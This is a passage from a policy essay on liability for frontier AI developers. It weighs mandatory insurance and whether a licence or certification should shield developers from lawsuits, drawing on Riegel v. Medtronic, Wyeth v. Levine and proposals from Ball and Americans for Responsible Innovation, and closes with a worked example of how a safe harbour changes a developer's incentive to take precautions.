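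For now, a law could require developers to carry perhaps $500 million of insurance, the same as the first layer of cover for a nuclear plant. The insurance would pay victims of smaller accidents and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. The requirement would not change the decision in the worked example, because it would reduce the cost of a 1% catastrophe risk by only a few million dollars, so licence conditions would have to deal with that risk.

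### Whether a licence should protect against lawsuits

If officials have examined and approved a model, the developer may argue that a jury should not be able to call it unreasonably dangerous. American courts accept this argument for some medical devices and generally reject it for brand-name drugs.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter after its most demanding review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. Federal law forbids states to set safety requirements for devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the FDA's, and the Supreme Court held that this bars most lawsuits over the safety of a device approved this way. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

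In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost part of an arm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Supreme Court let her keep the damages a jury had awarded. It noted that Congress had not restricted such lawsuits over prescription drugs, and that the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA permission. The Court added that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially as new risks emerge, and that lawsuits can uncover dangers.

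Both decisions depended mainly on what Congress had written, so Congress would need to specify whether an AI licence bars lawsuits. The reasons given in *Wyeth* for allowing lawsuits apply well to AI. A developer that controls access can add a filter overnight, it sees how customers misuse the model, and many dangers come to light only after release. A licence to train a model is also very weak evidence that the finished model is safe.

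The argument for a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions, starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity. This matters most when society gains more from the activity than the company does. In their theory, meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a company completely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

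Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes liability protection as a reward for certification. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that volunteered for a higher standard of care. A certified developer could not be sued in tort over its customers' misuse of its models, but consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. Competition between the bodies could produce better standards than a single regulator would. The bodies might also compete for developers by being lenient, although the proposal includes safeguards against a race to the lowest standard.

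A safe harbour can also correct a bad incentive elsewhere in the law. In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Mackenzie Arnold warned that if developers had to pay for harm done with stolen weights but could freely publish them, some might publish to avoid liability. As one remedy, he suggested combining strict liability with a safe harbour that developers could apply for.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) rejects such protection for developers. It proposes binding federal standards and government examiners, but no examination result would give developers immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability. Outside verifiers could have limited protection at first, while the government was also checking the same risks. They would lose it as the system came to rely on their work, because verifiers have less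 reason to be careful if they cannot be sued for carelessness.

Part of the group's case rests on Section 230. Carson told the Senate that when Congress passed it in 1996, only 7% of Americans had access to the internet and Google did not exist. The immunity stopped courts from working out sensible rules case by case, and it proved very hard to repeal. Even so, Carson's testimony included safe harbours "conditional on third-party review" among the things a federal law could offer. The group's position in August was therefore stricter than the one Carson, its president, took in March.

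Industry positions have also varied. OpenAI supported the broad liability protection in Illinois SB 3444, but Khan reports that its federal proposal in June relied on liability for severe harms and included no blanket safe harbour.

A safe harbour that shields licensed developers from lawsuits would weaken their incentive to take precautions, but less so for harms too large for them to pay for. Suppose a licensed developer with $20 billion could spend $30 million on a monitoring team that reduces the chance of a $2 billion accident from 5% to 3%. If victims can sue, the team saves the developer $40 million in expected damages, so the developer hires it. Under a safe harbour, the team saves the developer nothing, so the developer doesn't hire it. For a $200 billion catastrophe, the developer would ignore many worthwhile precautions even without a safe harbour, because it can't lose more than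 its $20 billion. Protection would therefore weaken its incentives less, but would also deprive the victims of the $20 billion it could have paid.

A complete safe harbour is therefore hard to justify for either kind of harm. Congress could instead treat a licence as evidence that the developer took care, or let it rule out punitive damages, which would be closer to Schwartzstein and Shleifer's reduced penalty. Either protection should apply only to dangers that officials tested for, and only if the developer gave them all of its own results. A developer whose model passed a test for cyberattacks could then cite its licence after a cyberattack on a hospital, but not after a poisoning.
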